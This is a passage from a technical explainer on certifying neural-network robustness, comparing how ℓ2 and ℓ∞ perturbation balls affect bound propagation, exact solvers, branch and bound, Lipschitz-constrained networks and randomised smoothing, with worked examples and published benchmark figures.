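An ℓ2 ball of radius ρ fits this form exactly, with c = x̂, A = ρI and no ε variables. A linear layer multiplies c, A and B by its weights and adds its biases to c. The range of neuron i is cᵢ ± (‖Aᵢ‖₂ + ‖Bᵢ‖₁), where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the i-th rows of A and B. The formula uses the ℓ2 dual norm for the shared variables and the ℓ1 dual norm for the independent ones.

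An unstable ReLU doesn't map a zonotope onto another zonotope, so the method has to enclose the result. The standard way is to put the ReLU between two parallel lines and use a new variable for the position between them:

ReLU(z) = λz + ν + νε, with λ = u/(u − l) and ν = −lu/(2(u − l))

The term λz still depends on φ, so bounds on later layers can account for several neurons sharing the same perturbation budget. This preserves more information than interval propagation does. But each unstable neuron also adds its own variable ε, which is independent of φ and of the other new variables.

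In the worked example, ReLU(xᵢ) becomes φᵢ/2 + 1/4 + εᵢ/4. The φ terms sum to at most √n/2, the constants to n/4 and the ε terms to at most n/4. The lower bound on f is therefore −(n + √n)/2, the same as CROWN's. The zonotope represents the input ball exactly but loses as much precision as CROWN at the ReLUs, because the errors in it can all reach their maximum at once.

A zonotope can also do worse than α-CROWN, because its two lines must be parallel. If we change the sign of f, the true minimum is 0. Setting α to 0 gives α-CROWN this exact bound, while the zonotope gives −√n/2. Plain CROWN's rule sets α to 1 here, which gives −√n, a looser bound than either. However, the zonotope gives the ranges of all the neurons in a single forward pass, whereas CROWN needs a backward pass for each neuron.

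Transformers use operations other than ReLU, so Bonaert and colleagues also worked out rules for softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and for products of two uncertain vectors. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports certified radii that are, on average, 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. The comparison is between whole verifiers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the ℓ2 budget.

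## What changes for exact verifiers?

When a bound is too loose, a complete verifier can divide the problem into cases, and with enough time it reaches the right answer under either norm. The norm affects how much computation each case takes and how many cases there are.

### A ReLU as a mixed-integer program

An unstable ReLU can be on or off, and a mixed-integer program records the choice in a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a preactivation z between l < 0 and u > 0, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode y = ReLU(z) as

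y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities make y zero, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth make y equal to z, and the first requires z ≥ 0.

The solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns each unstable ReLU into the same triangle that bound propagation uses. If this relaxed problem doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a neuron, sets its a to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and relaxes the rest again. The subproblems are the nodes of a tree.

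Stable neurons need no binary variable, so good starting values for l and u matter a great deal. On an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues had to treat an average of only 121 ReLUs per image as unstable. Verification took a mean of 3.5 seconds per image, and the solver never branched on over 95% of images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the solver hit the time limit on only 0.31% of images. Both networks were trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness, and the larger one classified only 27% of test images correctly.

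### One quadratic constraint

The ReLU encoding is the same for both norms, but the input set differs. An ℓ∞ ball adds 2n linear inequalities, so every node of the search remains a linear program. An ℓ2 ball adds one convex quadratic constraint, ‖x − x̂‖₂² ≤ ρ², which makes each node a second-order cone program, a convex problem whose constraints can limit Euclidean lengths. Solvers handle one such problem reliably, but a search may need to solve thousands, so warm starts, which reuse the parent node's solution, matter. The simplex method for linear programs describes a solution by listing the inequalities that hold with equality. A new node differs from its parent in one fixed variable, so the parent's list is nearly right and a few steps usually repair it. Solvers for cone programs mostly use interior-point methods, which approach the solution from inside the feasible set and gain much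 less from the parent's solution.

A solver can keep using linear programs if it approximates the ball with linear constraints and adds more as needed. In the two-pixel example, the margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.1 has a minimum of −0.1 over the box around the ball, at (0.4, 0.6). This point is outside the ball, so the solver adds the constraint x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.141, whose boundary touches the ball in the direction of that point. The minimum rises to 0.076, which is lower than the exact minimum of 0.1 over the ball but still positive, so it proves robustness. With thousands of pixels, a solver may need many such constraints.

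Tjeng and colleagues avoid the ball constraint by minimizing the squared distance from the original input to a misclassified one, which leaves all the constraints linear. If the nearest misclassified input is farther away than ρ, the original input is robust at radius ρ.

But l and u must hold wherever the solver searches, and without a ball the solver might have to search the whole range of valid images. An ℓ∞ experiment in the same paper indicates how much this can slow the solver. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of for the ball, the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the mean number of nodes from 2 to 650. An attack can reduce the slowdown, because the solver need not search beyond the distance of any adversarial example the attack finds.

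Even a verifier that uses the ball can start from bounds that are too loose. Tjeng and colleagues bound the first layer with interval arithmetic alone, which is exact for a box because the inputs vary independently. Inputs in a ball constrain one another, so the solver may add a binary variable for a neuron that is always active in the ball, such as the earlier one with preactivation 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.1. Using the dual norm corrects this in the first layer, but bound propagation still gives loose bounds in deeper layers.

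Tjeng and colleagues timed their verifier under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Fromherz and colleagues report that it took 100 to 1,000 seconds per image on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and that it performed best under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

SMT solvers built on linear arithmetic, such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, can't encode the ℓ2 ball exactly because its constraint contains the squares xᵢ². Solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic accept squares, but the complete ones can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. A linear solver could instead check a polytope that encloses the ball. A proof for the polytope would cover the ball, but a counterexample might lie outside the ball, and the solver would then have to add a tangent plane and try again. This loop may never end if the smallest margin over the ball is exactly zero.

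### Walking outward through linear regions

Another family of exact methods has no binary variables. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs holds on a polytope, and the network is linear there. The guarantee by Croce and colleagues uses only the region around the reference input. GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, continues into the neighbouring regions:

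1. Start in the region that contains x̂. Compute the distance from x̂ to each facet (each flat piece of the region's boundary) and put the facets in a queue, nearest first. Some facets are walls where a ReLU switches, and others are decision boundaries.
2. Take the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If it is a decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the exact size of the smallest adversarial change.
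4. If it is a wall, enter the region behind it, add that region's facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

This works because neighbouring regions always meet along whole facets, as Jordan and colleagues prove. Each facet therefore has one region on each side, and crossing it normally switches exactly one ReLU. The distance at the front of the queue is always a valid lower bound, so the search still provides a guarantee if it runs out of time.

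The norm only affects how GeoCert computes the distance to a facet. Under ℓ∞ this is a linear program, and under ℓ2 a quadratic program with linear constraints. Jordan and colleagues timed GeoCert and the mixed-integer verifier on two small networks that tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, with 128 images each:

| Method and network | Mean time, ℓ∞ | Mean time, ℓ2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer, 70 hidden neurons | 0.95 s | 4.03 s | 4.3 |
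| Mixed-integer, 40 hidden neurons | 0.69 s | 5.83 s | 8.5 |
| GeoCert, 70 hidden neurons | 1.30 s | 4.79 s | 3.7 |
| GeoCert, 40 hidden neurons | 4.03 s | 21.85 s | 5.4 |

This is the cleanest comparison of the two norms for exact search, because both methods find the exact distance without needing a radius for each norm. The search was about four to eight times slower under ℓ2, which is substantial but not prohibitive at this size. In the same experiment, a fast lower bound called Fast-Lip reached about 82% of the exact distance under ℓ2 and 71% under ℓ∞, so quick bounds aren't always looser under ℓ2, at least on networks this small.

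On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had certified larger radii than the mixed-integer verifier, such as 2.25 against 2.0 on one image. Part of that lead exists because the mixed-integer verifier only tried the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

GeoCert's weakness is the number of regions it has to examine, which in its basic form includes every region that touches the ball extending to the nearest decision boundary. Jordan and colleagues reduce this number by using a Lipschitz constant to postpone regions where the margin is still large. LayerCert, by Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), explores the regions layer by layer, so it can rule out a large region of the first layer without visiting all the smaller ones inside it. According to Fromherz and colleagues, LayerCert is up to ten times faster than GeoCert, but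 it still solves quadratic programs.

### Projection instead of optimisation

Fast Geometric Projections, the method of Fromherz and colleagues, replaces the distance to a facet with the distance to the whole plane that contains it. For the plane w·x + b = 0, the nearest point to x̂ in Euclidean distance and its distance are

p = x̂ − (w·x̂ + b)w/‖w‖₂² and |w·x̂ + b|/‖w‖₂

Backpropagation computes w for each neuron in a region. Once the length of w is known, only the dot product w·x̂ remains to be computed, and a graphics processor can compute thousands of these dot products at once.

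For a fixed radius, the algorithm visits every region with a facet whose plane lies within that radius of the input. A plane is never farther away than its facet, so the algorithm may visit some regions outside the radius, but it misses none within it. If it runs out of regions without meeting a decision boundary, the input is robust. If it meets one, it runs the network on the projection p. If the class changes at p, then p is an adversarial example. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "unknown".

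A classifier with one ReLU shows how this happens. Let the reference input be (0, 0) and the margin

2.1 − 3x₁ − x₂ + 3ReLU(x₁ − 0.5)

Where x₁ is below 0.5, the ReLU is off and the margin is 2.1 − 3x₁ − x₂. The nearest point where this expression is zero is (0.63, 0.21), at distance 0.66. But the ReLU is on at that point, so the actual margin is 0.39 and the class is unchanged. The nearest point where the actual margin is zero is (0.5, 0.6), at distance 0.78. The algorithm therefore answers "unknown" at both radius 0.7 and radius 0.8, although the classifier is robust at the first and not at the second. GeoCert would find (0.5, 0.6), because its quadratic program includes the condition x₁ ≤ 0.5.

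Fromherz and colleagues tested the method on 100 inputs per network, with 120 seconds for each input and an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. On the MNIST network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons (mnist20x3), the median time was 0.012 seconds, against 10.99 for GeoCert and 97.02 for mixed-integer programming. An input counts as settled here if the method proved it robust or found an adversarial example:

| Network | Projections: median time | Projections: settled | GeoCert: median time | GeoCert: settled |
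|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 s | 95 | 10.99 s | 91 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 0.174 s | 88 | 78.93 s | 58 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.389 s | 60 | over 120 s | 20 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.712 s | 60 | over 120 s | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | 0.025 s | 95 | 54.85 s | 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 0.087 s | 78 | over 120 s | 33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 0.057 s | 93 | over 120 s | 50 |

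The mixed-integer verifier settled 67 inputs on the first network and none on the others. Most of the unsettled inputs ended in timeouts, and at most seven per network ended in "unknown".

The larger networks were no harder to verify, because they were trained differently. Fromherz and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST networks with a method that Croce and colleagues designed to enlarge linear regions, which left fewer boundaries between regions near each input. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with another method, which keeps ReLUs stable, their verifier also settled all 100 inputs at radius 0.1, in a median of 0.058 seconds. That network gave a provably stable answer on 86 inputs, but the answer was correct on only 27. On networks with ordinary adversarial training, the verifier timed out on 37 of 100 inputs with only 120 or 180 hidden neurons.

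The projection can also use ℓ∞ distance, and Fromherz and colleagues repeated the test at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. Their median time on mnist20x3 was 0.004 seconds, compared with 0.36 for GeoCert and 0.017 for ERAN, which computes bounds and calls a mixed-integer solver if the bounds fail. They chose 0.01 to give a box of roughly the same volume as the ℓ2 ball. For MNIST, equal volume requires a radius of about 0.018, so the ℓ∞ problems were somewhat easier.

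ERAN settled all 600 inputs in this test, across six networks. It doesn't support ℓ2, and no tool in the ℓ2 test came close to settling every input. The projection method was also weaker at finding adversarial examples under ℓ∞. On the four MNIST networks, ERAN found 20 inputs that weren't robust, and the projection method found only 6. The nearest point on a plane is unique in Euclidean distance but often not in ℓ∞ distance. For example, every point (0.1, t) with t between −0.1 and 0.1 is a nearest point to the origin on the line x₁ = 0.1. The projection method picks one of the nearest points arbitrarily, and it may pick one that is not adversarial when another is.

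### Branch and bound

Most current complete verifiers combine case splitting with fast bounds. They compute a lower bound on the margin, and if it isn't positive, they split the problem in two and bound each half. They keep splitting the cases without a positive bound until none remain or they find a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) presents earlier verifiers as special cases of one framework and uses ℓ∞ robustness as its example of a property.

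The usual split is on an unstable ReLU, with z ≥ 0 in one case and z ≤ 0 in the other. Each case restricts the input, and the restricted set is no longer a ball or a box. β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN to branch and bound, deals with this through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Suppose that g·x + h is a lower bound on the margin in the case z ≥ 0. Since βz is never negative there, we can subtract it and then minimise over the full set. For a first-layer neuron with z = w·x + b, the result is

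(g − βw)·x̂ + h − βb − ρ‖g − βw‖

where the last norm is the dual norm. Every β gives a valid bound, and the verifier adjusts β to find a good one. For a neuron in a deeper layer, it subtracts β from that neuron's coefficient when the backward pass reaches its layer.

In the two-pixel example, suppose a neuron with preactivation x₁ − 0.5 is active. Without the multiplier, the bound on the margin is 0.1 over the ball and −0.1 over the box. With β = 3, the x₁ terms cancel and leave 2.6 − 4x₂. The bound is then 0.2 under both norms, which is exact.

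ReLU splitting is therefore as easy to set up for ℓ2 as for ℓ∞. It also avoids the difficulty of warm-starting cone programs. In the branch-and-bound version of their affine-image verifier, Chiu and colleagues start each subproblem from its parent's multipliers, so each one needs only a few optimisation steps.

The difficulty is the number of splits. Take the function from the previous section, f(x) = −(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)), over the unit ball with n = 100, and let the margin be 12 + f(x). The true minimum is 2, but CROWN's bound is −43. After some splits, let j neurons be active and m still unsplit. The bound is then

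12 − m/2 − √(j + m/4)

This is negative whenever m is 20 or more, however the other neurons are set, so the verifier must split at least 81 neurons in every case, which makes at least 2⁸¹ cases. Over a box, CROWN's bound for this function is exact, so no neurons need to be split. Real networks are less extreme, but the example shows why faster branching can't make up for a relaxation that doesn't account for the ℓ2 ball.

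### Splitting the input

A verifier can also split the input set, which works well when the network has few inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do with five. Cutting a box across one coordinate gives two smaller boxes, and the same formulas apply to each, with a smaller radius in that coordinate.

Cutting a ball through its centre gives two half-balls. Each half contains a full cross-section of radius ρ, so the smallest ball around it is the original ball, and a verifier that encloses each half in a ball again gains nothing from the cut. It can instead keep the cut as an extra constraint with its own multiplier, as for a first-layer ReLU. If all the cuts run along the coordinate axes, each piece is the intersection of a ball and a box. The one-dimensional search used for images with a valid pixel range then gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the piece, with slightly more computation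 than the dual-norm formula.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions don't. For two ReLUs with preactivations x₁ and x₂ in the unit ball and outputs y₁ and y₂, one such inequality is

y₁ + y₂ ≤ √2

The triangle relaxation alone allows y₁ + y₂ to reach 1.707, and adding this cut makes the bound on −(y₁ + y₂) exact. The cut doesn't hold over the surrounding box, where both outputs can be 1, so a program that derives its cuts from the box will never produce it. That program's cuts are still sound for the ball, but they don't use the ball's shape.

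GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to bound propagation, with a multiplier for each. BICCOS (Zhou et al., 2024) also derives cuts from the search itself. For example, if the verifier has proved the property for the case where neurons 1 and 2 are both active, it can exclude that combination from the rest of the search.

Two papers by Chiu and colleagues differ on whether GCP-CROWN is usable under ℓ2. In the 2025 SDP-CROWN paper, they added the ℓ2 constraint to the mixed-integer program that generates cuts for GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, so that the cuts would reflect the ball instead of the box. In the later affine-image paper, they kept BICCOS but left out GCP-CROWN because its cut generation "cannot generate proper cuts" for ℓ2 perturbations.

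The later paper doesn't explain what was wrong with the cuts. One possibility is that the solver accepted the quadratic constraint but still derived its cuts from only the linear part of the problem, which would make them valid but weak. That would fit the 2025 results, where GCP-CROWN verified at most one percentage point more than β-CROWN on each of the six CIFAR-10 networks. It would also explain why the paper kept BICCOS, since BICCOS derives its cuts from closed cases, using whatever bounds closed them. Whether or not this explanation is right, the 2025 figures for GCP-CROWN are poor evidence of what cutting planes designed for an ℓ2 ball could achieve.

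## Why do Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing favour ℓ2?

Lipschitz methods bound the norm of the change at each layer of the network, and the ℓ2 norm is much easier to control than the ℓ∞ norm. They do this without enclosing the ℓ2 ball in a box, whereas cutting planes and branching tighten a bound that doesn't reflect the ball's shape.

### From a constant to a radius

Suppose that the margin m(x) = c·f(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then for every input x,

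m(x) ≥ m(x̂) − L‖x − x̂‖

so the margin stays positive over the whole ball of radius ρ if m(x̂) > Lρ. The largest radius this argument can certify is m(x̂)/L. For a linear margin, L is the dual norm of the weights, which gives the radii 0.12 and 0.086 from the two-pixel example.

Some methods bound the Lipschitz constant L of the whole vector of scores instead of one margin. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector under ℓ2 and up to twice as fast under ℓ∞, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L for ℓ2 and by 2L for ℓ∞.

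A large margin does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around a CIFAR-10 image. It falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average of 146 per unit of distance. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of 0.24.

### The product of spectral norms

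Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard, but an upper bound is easy. Take two inputs and follow the Euclidean distance between them through the network:

1. A linear layer multiplies the distance by at most ‖W‖₂, the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest singular value. The biases cancel.
2. A ReLU never increases the distance, because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b| for each neuron.
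3. At the last layer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the margin to ‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖₂ times the distance that arrives there.

Multiplying these factors gives

L ≤ ‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖₂ · ‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖₂ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂

Chiu and colleagues call the resulting verifier LipNaive. The spectral norms don't depend on the image, so LipNaive computes them only once for the whole test set. This took 1.2 seconds for their largest CIFAR-10 network, which has 65,000 neurons.

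The product of the layers' norms can give an exact bound where bound propagation gives a very loose one. In the earlier example f(x) = −(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)), the first layer is the identity matrix, with spectral norm 1, and the last is a vector of n entries equal to −1, with length √n. The product is √n, so the lower bound over the unit ball is −√n, which is the true minimum. CROWN's bound is 28 times as far below zero when n is 3,072.

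On other networks the product is larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because the layers don't all stretch the same change the most. The small network with output −|x₁ − x₂| has spectral norms 1 and 2 and a last vector of length √2, so the product is 2.83, twice the true constant. The change that its middle layer stretches most raises one neuron and lowers the other equally, but its last layer responds most when both neurons rise together. In a deep network, the overestimates from such mismatches multiply across layers.

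### Why the ℓ∞ product is looser

The derivation also works for ℓ∞, with the largest ℓ1 norm of a row in place of the spectral norm. But row norms grow much faster with layer width. If a 784×784 matrix has independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/784, its spectral norm is about 2 and its largest row norm is about 24. Three such layers give a product of about 8 under ℓ2 and about 14,000 under ℓ∞.

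The ℓ∞ ball is larger, with corners at an ℓ2 distance of 28ε from its centre, but this explains only a factor of 28 in the difference between the two bounds. Even for ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ2 product therefore limits the change in any neuron after these three layers to 8 × 28ε = 224ε, about one-sixtieth of the limit from the ℓ∞ product.

The extra looseness comes from assuming the worst case at every layer. A typical change roughly keeps its ℓ2 length through one of these random layers, and the worst case is only twice that. Under ℓ∞, a random pattern of +ε and −ε gives a largest output of about 3.4ε, while the worst pattern gives 24ε. The worst pattern has to match the signs of one row, and its output won't usually match the signs of a row in the next layer.

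### LipSDP

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which gets a smaller Lipschitz constant by treating the layers together. If a preactivation changes by Δz, its ReLU's output changes by an amount Δy between 0 and Δz, so Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each of these quadratic inequalities a multiplier and uses semidefinite programming to find the smallest Lipschitz constant L that follows from them. Euclidean length suits this method because its square is also quadratic. On the network with output −|x₁ − x₂|, LipSDP finds the exact constant, √2.

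Computing a Lipschitz constant can be slow. Chiu and colleagues needed about 54 minutes for a small convolutional MNIST network, or about 15 minutes after splitting it into two-layer pieces. On the six networks where LipSDP finished, it raised verified accuracy over LipNaive by at most two percentage points.

### Networks built to have constant 1

A designer can choose layers for which the product bound is tight instead of searching for a better bound. An orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the linear layers cannot have the mismatch described above.

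Orthogonal matrices preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector, and ℓ∞ has no comparable family of layers. This is probably the strongest mathematical reason for the popularity of ℓ2 in this field. The only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ length of every vector are those that reorder the coordinates and possibly flip some signs, so they have no free parameters to adjust in training, whereas an orthogonal matrix of width 784 has 306,936.

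Preserving lengths also helps training. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, point out that a layer with Lipschitz constant 1 can shrink the gradient but not enlarge it. In a deep network, the gradient may then be close to zero by the time it reaches the early layers. Orthogonal layers avoid this, but ReLUs still lose information about negative values. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, kept that information by replacing each ReLU with two outputs, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x. Newer networks often sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead.

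One way to keep a weight matrix orthogonal is to train an unrestricted square matrix θ and use the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal, as the weights. In two dimensions, if θ − θᵀ has the rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), the result is a rotation by the angle t. Convolutions are harder to keep orthogonal because they need either a long series of repeated convolutions or a Fourier transform in every layer.

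*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids convolutions. It proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, apart from a possible change of sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions, reverses the mixing and applies another orthogonal matrix. It then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which made models with a billion or more parameters practical.

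A constant of 1 is useful only if the margins are large, so these networks also need a suitable loss function. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the margin has to exceed √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20, and training penalises margins that fall short of a target. The table gives the clean accuracy and certified accuracy, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues report:

| Network and dataset | Clean | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
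|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025), CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with generated training images, CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |

In 2022, Singla and Feizi's best result on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 was 67.1%. Much of the later improvement comes from extra training images made by a generative model. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 41.2% at radius 36/255. Another LipNeXt model of the same size, trained for larger radii, reached 22.4% at radius 1.

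Each certificate takes one run of the network, but its soundness depends on how the software computes the Lipschitz constant. Power iteration, the usual method for finding a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a flawed certifier declared 98.42% of MNIST images robust at radius 1.58, although attacks found too many adversarial examples for that to be true. They also note that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

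### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a Lipschitz bound by averaging, whatever the network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier is most likely to give for such a noisy copy. If the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

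R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

With two classes, the proof asks which base classifier would lose the most votes when the input moves by δ. Among all those that give class A with probability p_A at the original input, it is a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move, its probability of giving class A is

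Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.64 in the example.

The guarantee depends only on the ℓ2 length of δ because Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate is rotationally symmetric, so shifting it by a given ℓ2 distance has the same effect whether one pixel changes or all of them do. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p_A and p_B are all we know about the base classifier, the set of perturbations we can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method, because applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, even if the base classifier has no finite constant.

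Computing a large network's class probabilities under noise exactly is infeasible, so the certificate relies on sampling. The procedure guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input and then classifies 100,000 more. If 90,000 of these give class A, a lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.897, which reduces the radius slightly, to 0.63. The chance that a certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same class, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because the sample can't rule out a small probability of other classes.

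Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, changing σ where a larger radius required it. Their result at radius 1 is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached in 2026 with a much larger network. But each of their certificates took 110 seconds, whereas LipNeXt's guarantees need only one run of the network and have no sampling error.

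### No noise does much better for ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate always gives an ℓ∞ certificate with a radius √n times smaller. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 show that no other noise distribution removes the factor of √n for ℓ∞.

The argument in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. If an attacker brightens all n pixels by ε, the sum rises by nε. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel partly cancels, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√n. The attack therefore changes the sum by more than the noise usually does once ε is a modest multiple of σ/√n, whatever the distribution of the noise in each pixel.

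For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0116. Kumar and colleagues prove that no other independent, symmetric and continuous noise with the same σ can certify a radius above 0.0202, which is less than twice as large. Noise spread evenly over a box certifies a far smaller radius, below 2√3σ/n, or 0.0006 here, although it might seem best suited to ℓ∞.

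Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. They show that noise which protects every base classifier within a fixed ℓ∞ radius must have variance that grows in proportion to n in at least 99% of the pixels. This is because the corners of the ℓ∞ box lie √n·ε from its centre, and the noise has to mask a shift of that length. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also finds that the ℓ∞ radius can be at most of order 1/√n, and notes that Gaussian noise achieves this up to a constant.

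These limits are less severe for high-resolution images than they sound. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise. If it has k times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of k×k pixels cuts the noise by a factor of k, so σ can be k times as large. The ℓ2 radius then grows by a factor of k, but so does √n, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the vote and must hold for every base classifier. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions a method that gets larger radii by collecting more information about the base classifier but is 100 times slower.

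### Networks built for ℓ∞

Orthogonal layers don't help much with ℓ∞, and restricting row norms instead limits what ordinary layers can compute. If the ℓ1 norm of each row is at most 1, a neuron can only take a kind of weighted average of its inputs. Suppose a network has to tell an all-black image from images with at least one white pixel. These differ by 1 in some coordinate, so the best possible ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. A neuron that averages all n pixels changes by only 1/n when one pixel turns white, which gives a radius of 1/(2n). Using the largest pixel value would achieve the radius of 0.5, but a ReLU network has to build a maximum from differences, as in max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and the row that computes b − a has an ℓ1 norm of 2, which exceeds the limit.

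In 2021 Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed a neuron that measures an ℓ∞ distance directly:

y = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

By the triangle inequality, y changes by no more than the ℓ∞ length of the change in x, so a network made of these neurons has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever their weights w are. A single neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 computes the largest pixel value and solves the black-image problem at the full radius of 0.5.

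Suppose a two-class classifier scores each class by minus the ℓ∞ distance from x to a prototype. The prototypes are (0.2, 0.3) for class A and (0.9, 0.8) for class B. At x = (0.4, 0.4), the distances are 0.2 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.3. Dividing by 2 gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. This radius is exact because the point (0.55, 0.55), at ℓ∞ distance 0.15 from x, is 0.35 from both prototypes.

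Networks built from ℓ∞ distances are hard to train because each distance usually depends on one coordinate at a time, so most weights get no gradient. Zhang and colleagues begin with a smoother ℓp distance and raise p during training. In 2022 they improved the loss function, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

Ordinary layers can also work in principle if the activation sorts values. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with suitable weight limits and sorting activations can approximate any real-valued function with a given ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. They note that the proof doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2, and it doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it. The preference for ℓ2 therefore comes from which networks people can build and train, rather than from a limit on what an ℓ∞ network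 could represent.

### Applying these methods to an existing network

Smoothing can use an existing network as its base classifier, but the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A network trained without heavy noise tends to misclassify noisy copies of an input, so Cohen and colleagues train theirs on noisy images. Later methods avoid retraining by putting a denoiser in front of the existing classifier.

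A Lipschitz certificate does cover the network's own answer, and LipNaive accepts any feedforward ReLU network, but an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is usually too large to be useful. In the 56-layer example, any valid constant for the margin is at least 146, so even the exact constant couldn't certify a radius above 0.07 at that image. Multiplying the layers' norms would normally certify a much smaller radius. The networks in the LipNeXt comparison avoid this problem because their designers controlled the constant throughout training.

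## How can a fast verifier keep the shape of the ball?

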